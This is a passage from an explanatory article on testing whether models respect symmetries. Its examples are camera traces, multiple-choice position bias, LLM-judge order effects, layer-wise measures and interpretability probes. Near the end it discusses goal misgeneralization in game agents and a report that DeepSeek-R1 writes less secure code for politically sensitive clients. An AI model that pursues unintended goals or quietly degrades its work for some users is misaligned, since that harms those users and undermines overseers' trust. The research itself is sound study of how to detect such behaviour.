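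An earlier version of the idea comes from physics. In *Asking 'which is real?' to refute symmetries*, Tombs and Lester (2021) trained a model to distinguish a real observation from a transformed copy of it, given both. In an invented example, a cylindrical particle detector had a patch that recorded nothing, and the model learned that any observation there was probably a rotated copy. When they excluded copies that the detector could not have recorded, the evidence of asymmetry weakened. The remaining evidence came from an offset they had built into the data, and it disappeared when they removed the offset too. With real data they would not have known about the offset, and they say it would take further investigation to tell a physical effect from a miscalibrated instrument.

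### Traces of the camera

Photographs raise the same problem because cameras and file formats both leave marks on images. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect mirrored photographs, using 700,000 Instagram pictures of people. When they shrank each picture to a fixed size, the network was right 92% of the time, although people find the task difficult. Maps of the regions that mattered most to the network often lit up near the corners, where there was little to see. Accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers instead cut a random window out of each picture, and then to 74% when they used only pictures without text, since text makes mirroring obvious.

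Lin and colleagues suspected that the corners contained traces of image processing. To work out which processes could leave such traces, they asked whether the order of two steps matters. Write T for mirroring and J for the processing. If

J(Tx) = TJ(x)

for every image x, then processing a mirrored scene gives the same file as mirroring a processed one, and the processing can't introduce a difference between left and right. If the two sides differ, it may.

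JPEG compression fails this condition for most image widths. It divides the image into blocks, starting from the left, and the largest blocks are 16 pixels wide. If the width is not a multiple of 16, an incomplete block is left at the right edge, and mirroring the image moves it to the left. Demosaicing fails the condition when the width is even. Each point on a typical camera sensor records only red, green or blue, in a repeating grid, and demosaicing estimates the two missing colours. The grid is its own mirror image only if the width is odd. No odd number is a multiple of 16, so an image that has gone through both steps always fails the condition.

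The researchers then replaced the image content with random noise, generated so that each image was as likely as its mirror image. They applied one or both processes to these images and trained a new network for each combination to detect mirroring.

| Processing | 99 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Chance | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| JPEG | Near perfect | Near perfect | Chance |
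| Both | Near perfect | Near perfect | Near perfect |

All nine results matched the predictions. As there was no content to be asymmetric, only the processing could have given the mirrored images away.

Random cropping hid the traces of either process alone, but when both had been applied, a network still reached 100% on cropped noise. The 80% on cropped photographs may therefore be partly due to traces left by the camera, so the drop from 92% to 80% doesn't measure how much those traces contributed. Lin and colleagues noticed that some of the later networks still focused on sharp edges.

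Separate evidence suggests that some asymmetries come from real content. When the researchers grouped the text-free photographs by the region that mattered most, some groups centred on wristwatches, which people usually wear on the left, and others on shirt collars, which tend to button on one side. On a collection of faces, accuracy was 81%, and one group centred on the hair. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as from right to left. A network trained on those faces scored only 60% on a second collection, so part of the 81% may reflect how the first collection was assembled.

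These networks were trained only to detect mirroring, so they show which cues exist, but a network trained to recognise dogs might ignore all of them. A tester with access to unprocessed images could adapt the same idea to find out, by mirroring one copy of an image before processing and another copy afterwards. Both copies would show the mirrored scene, so any difference in the dog classifier's scores could only come from the processing.

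### Letters and positions

Multiple-choice questions encode each option with a letter and a place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that this encoding could affect the scores of 20 language models. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, scored 53.1% on MMLU. Moving every correct answer to A raised its score to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%.

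The model might have favored either the letter A or the first option, which are the same in an ordinary question. Zheng and colleagues separated the two possibilities in two ways. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. They calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and measured the bias as the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this spread was 5.5 points with the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the bias was mostly toward letters. Replacing A to D with the numbers 1 to 4 reduced the spread only to 3.8, and putting the letters in brackets raised it to 8.1.

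The results were less clear for other models. Without the letters, LLaMA 30B still had a pronounced preference for certain positions. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the spread on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out. The comparison is also imperfect because removing the letters changes how a model has to answer. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts.

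The experiment traced the asymmetry to the letters but did not show why the models preferred some letters to others. Models of different sizes trained on the same data did not share a consistent pattern, which suggests that the cause is not simply that some letters are more often correct in the training data. Zheng and colleagues could only speculate that data, model size and training settings interact.

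### Why some answers flip and others do not

Zheng and colleagues describe the model's choice as a product of two things:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

As an invented example, suppose a model's preference is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and its belief in the correct option is 0.55. If the correct option is at A, the products of preference and belief are 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 for A and 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for B, so the model chooses correctly. If the correct option is at B, the products are 0.27 for A and 0.22 for B, so the model wrongly chooses A. With a belief of 0.9, it would choose correctly in both orders. The preference for A changes the answer only when the model is nearly undecided.

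The flip rate, the share of questions on which reordering changes the answer, depends on uncertainty as well as preference. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 model checkpoints on 12 benchmarks in which the flip rate varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while the imbalance between letters varied with the estimated preference. In *Maya a1* (2026), a model built to choose between listed options had a flip rate of 19.7% on English questions and 36.4% on questions in languages where it was close to guessing.

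In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured both quantities in four models. They asked each MMLU question with its options in four rotations and counted a flip if the model's four answers were not all the same.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Spread between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points |
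| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions but was almost equally accurate wherever the correct answer appeared. A general preference for one letter or position can hardly explain these flips, which more likely come from near-ties or effects that differ from question to question. When Llama reasoned before answering, its spread fell to 0.8 points, but its flip rate barely changed, at 53.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of easier school science questions, flip rates ranged from 6.1% to 30.0%.

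Hanna and Feng also found an apparent position effect that was not caused by position. They had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, so the order could not matter, but the model still did worse when the correct answer was D. Many of those answers were of the "all of the above" kind, which makes no sense in isolation, and 37 of the 41 correct answers of this kind were at D. Without these questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%. A tester who used only the published order might have attributed the lower accuracy to the letter D.

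*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) avoids this problem by testing every order of the options. According to *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a preference may still exist but almost never changes an answer. Strong current models could pass an option-order test for this reason alone, and the preference's effect could reappear on harder questions. Longer lists also make the preference easier to detect, as *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found when it increased the number of options.

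### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Swapping the order of the answers should not change the winner. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, presenting each pair in both orders and measuring how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

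Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more biased than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.5 points versus 0.2), but GPT-5.4 was more biased than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (8.3 versus 1.3). The researchers switched off built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results. Newer models have since replaced several of those they tested.

Norman and colleagues also repeated identical queries. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias but also the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so its bias was not sampling noise. A developer who checked only whether the judge gave stable verdicts would have rated it excellent. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) likewise measured stability under repetition separately from consistency under swapping, in 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations.

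Other measurements from 2026 show larger effects:

- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries made the verdict follow the position in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, when the judges had to pick a winner.
- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared answers containing advertisements and could declare a tie, the average rate of inconsistent verdicts was 31.4%, and the best judge's was 24.4%.
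- In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first.

Forcing a choice between two nearly equal summaries probably raises the first of these rates, because the judge cannot report a tie. The third result is a reason not to treat a bias as a fixed property of a model, since Norman and colleagues found a departure of only 4.1 points for the same Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench.

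*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) separates order from noise more directly. Its judges chose a score from a list. The experiment collected ten judgments per item, either with the list in ten balanced orders or with the same order ten times. Scores from the balanced orders agreed detectably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and never worse. Both methods used the same number of queries, so the improvement came from varying the order. The improvement appeared in the judges with the strongest bias. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a systematic bias.

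None of these judge experiments shows whether a judge is biased toward a position or a label. Swapping two answers usually changes both, since the answer that was first and called A becomes second and called B. Shuffling the labels, as Zheng and colleagues did, would separate the two biases here too.

### What each cause predicts

The experiments suggest five changes a tester can make, and how a violation should respond to them depends on its cause. In the table, T marks a prediction that at least one experiment has tested, and R marks one based on reasoning alone.

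| Cause | New random seeds | Balanced data | Different encoding | More capacity or search | Repeated query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven data | Same inputs favoured again (T) | Shrinks (T) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Stays (R) |
| Encoding artifact | Returns, perhaps in another direction (R) | Stays (T) | Shrinks or changes direction (T) | Little change (R) | Stays (T) |
| Limited capacity or search | Returns, favouring other inputs (T) | Stays (T) | May favour other inputs (T) | Shrinks, though not steadily (T) | Stays (T) |
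| Chance in training | Moves to other inputs (R) | Shrinks only if the data also grow (R) | Moves to other inputs after retraining (R) | May shrink (R) | Stays (R) |
| Sampling noise | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Little change (R) | Shrinks if the model becomes surer (R) | Appears between identical queries and averages out (T) |

The first row is based on the ModelNet40 tests. For the second row, the noise images show that a processing trace survives in perfectly balanced content, but they don't show that a model trained for another purpose would use it. Changing the image width and removing the option letters tested the effect of a different encoding, and the evidence on repetition comes from Qwen's verdicts, which were stable but biased. The third row is based on Chlon and Chlon's small attention heads and on the chess engines, including the experiments that changed Stockfish's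 move order. Its first prediction is shaky because the only three heads used to test it favoured similar directions. Fluri and colleagues tested the last row by asking GPT-4 the same forecasting question several times.

A single T may be based on one model or one dataset, and causes can combine. A mild preference for a letter together with a near-tie produces a flip that neither would produce alone, so removing either one would eliminate the flip. A tester who removed only one of them would credit it with the whole effect.

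The table omits two causes from the original list because these changes can't isolate them. If the task doesn't really have the assumed symmetry, the difference would survive every change except forcing the model to be symmetric, which would make the model less accurate. An unintended goal learned from uneven data would respond to the changes like any other feature learned from such data, so the first row fits both.

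The columns also differ in who can use them. An outsider with query access can repeat a question, rewrite it and sometimes allow the model more search or reasoning, which is often enough to identify sampling noise or a preference for a letter. Balancing the data or changing the seed requires training the model again, which is cheap for a network that sorts 3D shapes but extremely expensive for a large language model. To tell whether uneven data or limited capacity caused an asymmetry in a large model, researchers will therefore usually have to rely on experiments with smaller models or on evidence from inside the network.

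## What looking inside the model adds

Anyone with a model's weights can examine them and the activations they produce. This can show where in the network an asymmetry arises and sometimes how the network handles the symmetry. Showing that the output relies on an asymmetry found inside the network is harder.

### Dividing a violation among the layers

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, proposed a way to find out which layers cause a violation. The Lie derivative measures how fast a model departs from a continuous symmetry as the transformation begins. For rotation, the tester turns the input by a small angle t, turns the output back if it should have rotated too, subtracts the original output and divides by t:

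Lf(x) = lim (t → 0) [ g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) − f(x) ] / t

Gruver and colleagues square the size of this quantity, divide it by the number of outputs and average it over many inputs.

For a rod that runs from the origin to (x₁, x₂), the network that uses only the first coordinate predicts a length of x₁. Turning the rod by t changes the prediction to x₁ cos t − x₂ sin t, so the Lie derivative is −x₂. For a rod of length 1 at 45 degrees, that is −0.71. The correct formula, √(x₁² + x₂²), has a Lie derivative of zero everywhere. But the faulty network's derivative is also zero when the rod lies along the first axis, even though a quarter-turn would change its prediction for a rod of length 1 from 1 to 0. So the derivative must be zero at every possible input, not just on the training data, to prove rotational symmetry. The measure also can't test mirror images or swapped names, because these changes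 can't be made arbitrarily small.

Its main advantage is that it obeys the chain rule. If a network applies h and then f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x)

where J, the Jacobian, records how strongly f responds to each of its inputs. The first term is the violation that f introduces, and the second is the violation from h after f has magnified or shrunk it. Repeating this step gives one contribution per layer. The contributions add up to the total, but their sizes do not, because they can cancel. If one layer contributes +3 and the next −2.9, a chart of sizes shows two serious faults in a network whose violation is only 0.1.

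### Aliasing in image networks

Gruver and colleagues tested 410 image classifiers and found that convolutional networks and vision transformers with the same accuracy did not differ significantly in how well they handled shifts. Convolutional networks might have been expected to do better, because they slide the same filters across an image, while vision transformers cut it into patches. More accurate models violated shift symmetry less. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced violations more than a blurring filter designed to reduce them.

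The layer-by-layer analysis, on 100 images, suggested that aliasing was a cause. Aliasing occurs when a grid too coarse for a fine pattern records it as a different, broader one. For example, nine ripples sampled at ten points look like a single ripple, which moves left when the real pattern moves right. In convolutional networks, much of the violation came from nonlinear steps and from layers that shrink the image. In transformers, the largest single contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. All these steps can cause aliasing. In one convolutional network, the breakdown by layer was almost the same for rotations and changes of scale as for shifts, which also suggests that aliasing is the common cause.

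Here internal evidence identified a likely cause, an encoding artifact that arises inside the network, without retraining. This case also shows that a built-in symmetry can fail in practice. For both architectures, violations were larger on unfamiliar images, such as medical scans, so an audit using only familiar images would understate them.

### When the measure expects the wrong transformation

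These results are several years old, but the measure is still in use. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts it to test whether a network depends on how often a signal was sampled. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found that the measure has a serious weakness when applied to hidden layers. The paper compared four networks that process point clouds, one of which respects rotation exactly. Lower scores should mean more symmetry.

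| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative ranked the exact network last and the untrained one first. To use it on a hidden layer, a tester must specify how that layer's features should change when the input rotates, and the usual assumption was wrong for the exact network. The untrained network came first because its features barely changed from one input to another.

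The other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), does not rely on this assumption. It compares how similar inputs are to one another inside the network before and after all of them are rotated. However, in one test, relabelling a layer's outputs reduced CKA from 1 to 0.04 even though no information was lost. CKA is also barely sensitive to aliasing.

This criticism doesn't undermine Gruver and colleagues' comparison of architectures, because class scores should stay the same when an image shifts. It applies more to their division of the violation among layers, since a different assumption about the hidden features would attribute some of the violation to different layers.

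### Whether learning spreads across an orbit

Such a measure can locate an asymmetry but can't explain why the network failed to learn the symmetry. Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026) instead studied the learning process in *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*. They trained two types of network to predict how fluids flow, then calculated whether a training step on one example would also reduce the error on a rotated or shifted copy of it.

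In one dataset, half-turns and diagonal reflections left the distribution of starting conditions unchanged, but quarter-turns and left-right flips did not. The networks performed well on examples transformed in the first two ways. Under quarter-turns and left-right flips, their error rose by a factor of nearly 10,000, and a training step on the original example barely reduced the error on the transformed copy.

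Uneven data can't be the whole explanation, because the starting conditions were also uneven under shifts, and the networks still satisfied the shift symmetry to within about 1%. Training on one example did help with its shifted copies. The internal measure therefore distinguished two cases that testing the data alone would not have separated. The evidence is still a correlation, mostly measured late in training, and the experiment doesn't show what would have made training on one example also help with its quarter-turned copies.

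### Families of rotated and mirrored detectors

Individual neurons can also show how a network represents a symmetry. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that many neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are transformed copies of one another. Its curve detectors come in ten orientations, so rotating an image that activates one of them activates another. Deeper in the network, mirrored pairs are more common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right.

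The weights had the same structure. If T(a) is the rotated counterpart of neuron a, then approximately

weight from a to b = weight from T(a) to T(b)

The network can then combine a family of detectors into one that responds regardless of the transformation. InceptionV1, for example, combined its detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responded to both.

Olah and colleagues noted that some families are missing a transformed neuron, and that some members are wired slightly differently from the rest. Suppose an auditor finds a detector for left-facing dog heads but no partner for right-facing ones. The training photographs may have contained few right-facing dogs, in which case the model should do worse on mirrored pictures of left-facing dogs. A partner with unusually weak connections would suggest a milder version of the same problem.

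But the feature may exist without having a neuron of its own. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Among these features, Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family of curve-detecting neurons.

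The network may also not need the missing detector. Bökman and Kahl (2023) point out in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that if a feature appears in several orientations in every image, recognising one is enough. Bicycle wheels have spokes in all directions, so a network could recognise them with a detector for vertical spokes alone. A missing detector is therefore a reason to test the network on the corresponding mirrored or rotated inputs, and the result shows whether the absence matters.

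### Sparse autoencoders that respect symmetry

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate dictionary entry for each orientation of the same feature, which makes the dictionary larger and harder to interpret. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the feature from its orientation. Their autoencoder learns to give every rotated version of an image the same features. A matrix M, learned separately, predicts how the model's activations change when the image makes a quarter-turn:

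activations(rotated image) ≈ M × activations(original image)

The table shows how much of the variation in the rotated images' activations this prediction explained, compared with assuming that the activations stay the same.

| Model | Using M | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, simple shapes | 99% | 18% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 98% | 95% |
| Galaxy classifier | 94% | 91% |
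| Blood-cell model | 88% | 78% |

The convolutional network's activations changed greatly under rotation, but in an almost perfectly regular way. A tester who measured only the size of the change would have concluded that this network had learned the symmetry worst.

On images of galaxies and blood cells, classifiers trained on the new features were more accurate than those trained on features from the other autoencoders, although the new autoencoders generally reproduced the original activations less well. The new features are more useful for recognising what is in an image, but they can hide the asymmetry an auditor is looking for, because the method pushes them to be the same for every orientation. An auditor would also have to examine what the features and M leave unexplained, such as the remaining 12% in the blood-cell model. That remainder is not necessarily a fault, because activations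 can change in a regular way that no single matrix describes.

### How transformers become insensitive to rotation, shifts and scale

Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked for the mechanisms behind the symmetries their small transformers had learned. Symmetries that were easy to learn separately were harder to learn in combination. The networks stayed fairly accurate when a single change was larger than any in training.

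The network handles rotation through its attention scores, which determine how much each point in a cloud draws on the others. Apart from a constant factor, the score for points x and y is xᵀBy, where B is a learned matrix. If B is the identity matrix, the score is the inner product x · y, which doesn't change when both points rotate together. For example, the score for (3, 4) and (1, 2) is 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter-turn moves the points to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and their score is 8 + 3 = 11. If B gave the first coordinate double weight, the same turn would raise the score from 14 to 19. In the trained network, the attention pattern stayed nearly the same when the cloud rotated.

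For shifts, attention in the first block often concentrated on a single landmark point, and its output tended to point opposite to the activations it was added to. This fits a mechanism that subtracts the landmark's position from every other point's. If every point moves by 2, the landmark does too, so the differences stay the same. For scale, the networks relied on a normalisation step that removes the overall size of the activations.

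Stripped-down networks with only the relevant parts could learn each invariance. When the researchers removed the path that carries the original coordinates past the attention step, the network had nothing to subtract the landmark from and could no longer both solve the task and ignore shifts. These experiments show which parts are enough to produce each invariance. The researchers did not alter the mechanisms inside the full trained networks, so they haven't shown that those networks depend on these mechanisms.

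The weights were not all symmetric either. In networks trained to predict directions that turn with the object, one weight matrix had to be a multiple of the identity to preserve rotational symmetry for every possible input. It was not, but its outputs were almost symmetric on the test data. An auditor who inspected only that matrix would have expected a larger violation than the test data showed.

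### Symmetric outputs from asymmetric parts

A network can even be perfectly symmetric with an asymmetric interior. This one returns the larger of two numbers:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

For a = 5 and b = 3, the three hidden units are 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. With the numbers swapped, the units are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is again 5. f(a, b) equals f(b, a) for every pair, even though the weights seem to favour the second number, with two units that read b alone and none that reads a alone. The first unit compensates by adding a − b when a is larger.

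Bökman and Kahl prove that such cases are impossible in certain two-layer networks with square, invertible weight matrices, but possible in general. To measure how common internal symmetry is in trained image networks, they also mirrored every filter in a network, reordered the mirrored filters to match the originals as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every filter has a mirror twin or is its own mirror image, the averaging should reduce accuracy only slightly.

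| Training of a ResNet-50 classifier | Output asymmetry under mirroring | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, newer recipe | 0.28 | 5.5% |
| Labelled images, older recipe | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| Older recipe plus consistency loss | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| BYOL | 0.29 | 11.8% |
| DINO | 0.17 | 16.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.16 | 8.1% |
| SimSiam | 0.17 | 12.1% |

The consistency loss also made the interior nearly symmetric, although it doesn't refer to the filters. Asymmetric filters are therefore some evidence of an asymmetric output in networks trained with labels. The last four networks learned their features mainly from unlabelled images. Three of them had more symmetric outputs than either ordinary labelled network but lost far more accuracy when averaged. The method for matching filters is imperfect, so part of that loss may come from bad matches.

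In the same experiments, mirroring all the filters lowered the older labelled network's accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%, although a perfectly mirrored network should do equally well on photographs. Bökman and Kahl traced this small encoding artifact to the image width of 224 pixels. Some layers move across the image two pixels at a time from the left edge, so with an even width they don't reach the right edge.

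### Information that is present but unused

Researchers often use a probe to look for a property inside a model. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a noughts-and-crosses board has been rotated, the network has kept that information, but the network's score may not depend on it. The usual causal test is activation patching, in which researchers copy some activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.

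Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the corresponding parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe worked about equally well at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at one early layer.

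More training data doesn't necessarily fix a probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes read a variable accurately from a small transformer, but using their directions to change the transformer's behaviour failed, even when the probes had been trained on every possible input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method that removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The probe's accuracy did not reliably predict the size of that change.

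None of these experiments concerned a task symmetry, but an audit for asymmetry raises the same problem. Comparing a network that has a built-in symmetry with an ordinary one raises a second problem. If one of the two is better trained, a difference between their probe or patching results may have nothing to do with symmetry.

Patching suits symmetry tests because two members of an orbit provide a natural pair of runs. Suppose the value network scores one board 0.8 and the same board rotated a quarter turn −0.3. If copying one group of activations from the first run into the second raises the second score to 0.7, that group accounts for most of the difference. This is informative only if the group is small, because copying every activation at a layer that all later computation depends on always reproduces the first score exactly. If the hidden features themselves should rotate with the board,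 the tester also has to rotate the copied activations, which again requires knowing how they transform.

A successful intervention is the best available evidence that a model relies on something inside it. For example, when Karvonen and Marks removed a direction linked to race or gender from hiring models, the gaps between groups nearly closed. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that if altering one set of components changes the behaviour, altering a different set might change it too. The activations that carry the difference between two boards may also be passing on an error from an earlier layer, and patching alone doesn't show whether that error began with a spurious feature or with a position the network rarely saw in training.

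## Can an asymmetry reveal an unintended goal?

An unintended goal would worry an overseer more than any other cause of asymmetry, because a model can apply all its skill to pursuing the wrong goal. It is also hard to distinguish from a spurious feature, since balancing uneven data would weaken both. A tester therefore needs situations in which the intended goal and a suspected alternative would lead to different behaviour.

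### The coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such situations for game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

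Another agent played a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The mazes varied, but during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the top right corner.

Moving the target is an equivariance test. Let x be a maze, gx the same maze with the cheese on another square, and f(x) the square where the mouse ends up. A mouse that goes for the cheese obeys

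f(gx) = g f(x)

because its end point moves with the cheese. The trained mouse obeyed f(gx) = f(x) instead. It was invariant to a change it should have followed, and no test that left the cheese in its corner could have shown this.

Mirroring the whole maze would also work, because the cheese would move to the top left and a mouse that heads for the top right would no longer find it. A mirrored CoinRun level would be less informative, because the agent would have to run left, which it had hardly practised. If it got stuck, the tester couldn't tell whether it had the wrong goal or lacked the skill. Moving only the coin avoids this problem because the rest of the level stays familiar.

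The computer generated the levels at random, but the location of the coin or cheese didn't vary enough. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right and still reports the same fault. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agent was much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find them anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and kept using location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the maze with a method that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

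Even the agent that had only seen coins at the far end collected them somewhat more often than it would have by accident, so it had not learned to ignore them completely. *CoinRun* warns against reading much into a similar small advantage in its own agent, which may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

### A goal or a habit

The coin agent may have the goal of reaching the far end of the level and choose its actions because they lead there, or it may only have a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. Both produce the same path in levels that run from left to right. The difference matters because the habit fails when the usual movements stop working, while an agent with the goal looks for another route.

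Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was aiming for the end wall by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not aiming for the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, one in its behaviour and one in its critic. The experiment favours "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of the behaviour, but moving right could still be either a goal or a habit.

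The mouse is better evidence of a goal. Each maze was different, so getting to the corner could mean taking detours, and repeating a single movement would not have been enough. A third agent's behavior is evidence against a goal. It was rewarded for opening chests with keys, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. That looks more like a reaction to anything that resembles a key than a plan.

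To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues calculated how probable a path is if it comes from an agent with some goal, and how probable it is if it comes from a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal. They averaged over the possible goals in the first case and the possible devices in the second. A policy has an unintended goal if it earns little reward and the agent hypothesis explains its paths better than the device hypothesis does.

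They tried this on a small grid where any open square could be the goal. The probability of an agent was 99.99% for a path that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 7% for a memorised path that went wrong once the starting point moved. But the researchers constructed these paths for the test rather than taking them from the coin or maze agents. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and it needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which nobody could write for a language model.

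### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

For a language model, the equivalent of moving the coin is changing who benefits from the work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports such a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of a short instruction about the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The client was irrelevant to the task, like an applicant's name in a hiring audit. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another language model rate the security of the code.

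With no client named, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The widely repeated figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase. In the Tibet example, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

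That comparison changes two things, since the baseline has neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system without a location, which a swap test needs. The evidence for this example is also weak. Each version received 250 answers, so if the answers are independent, 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. With 120 comparisons, about six would reach the 5% threshold by chance alone. CrowdStrike doesn't say which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size after a Bonferroni correction, it would need about 1,000 answers per version.

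However, we would not expect chance differences to fall on the groups that the Chinese government considers most sensitive. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. So R1 probably responds to these names, but how much they affect the security of its code is uncertain.

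Press coverage did not add an independent test. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, relies on CrowdStrike's results, as does VentureBeat, which described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulations. CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and said it lacked the information to establish the cause. Several explanations are possible, and each suggests a further test:

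- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training spoils a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. CrowdStrike considers this plausible. Training R1 to follow the government's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and the association may have spread to its code. Comparing copies of the model from before and after that training would test this.
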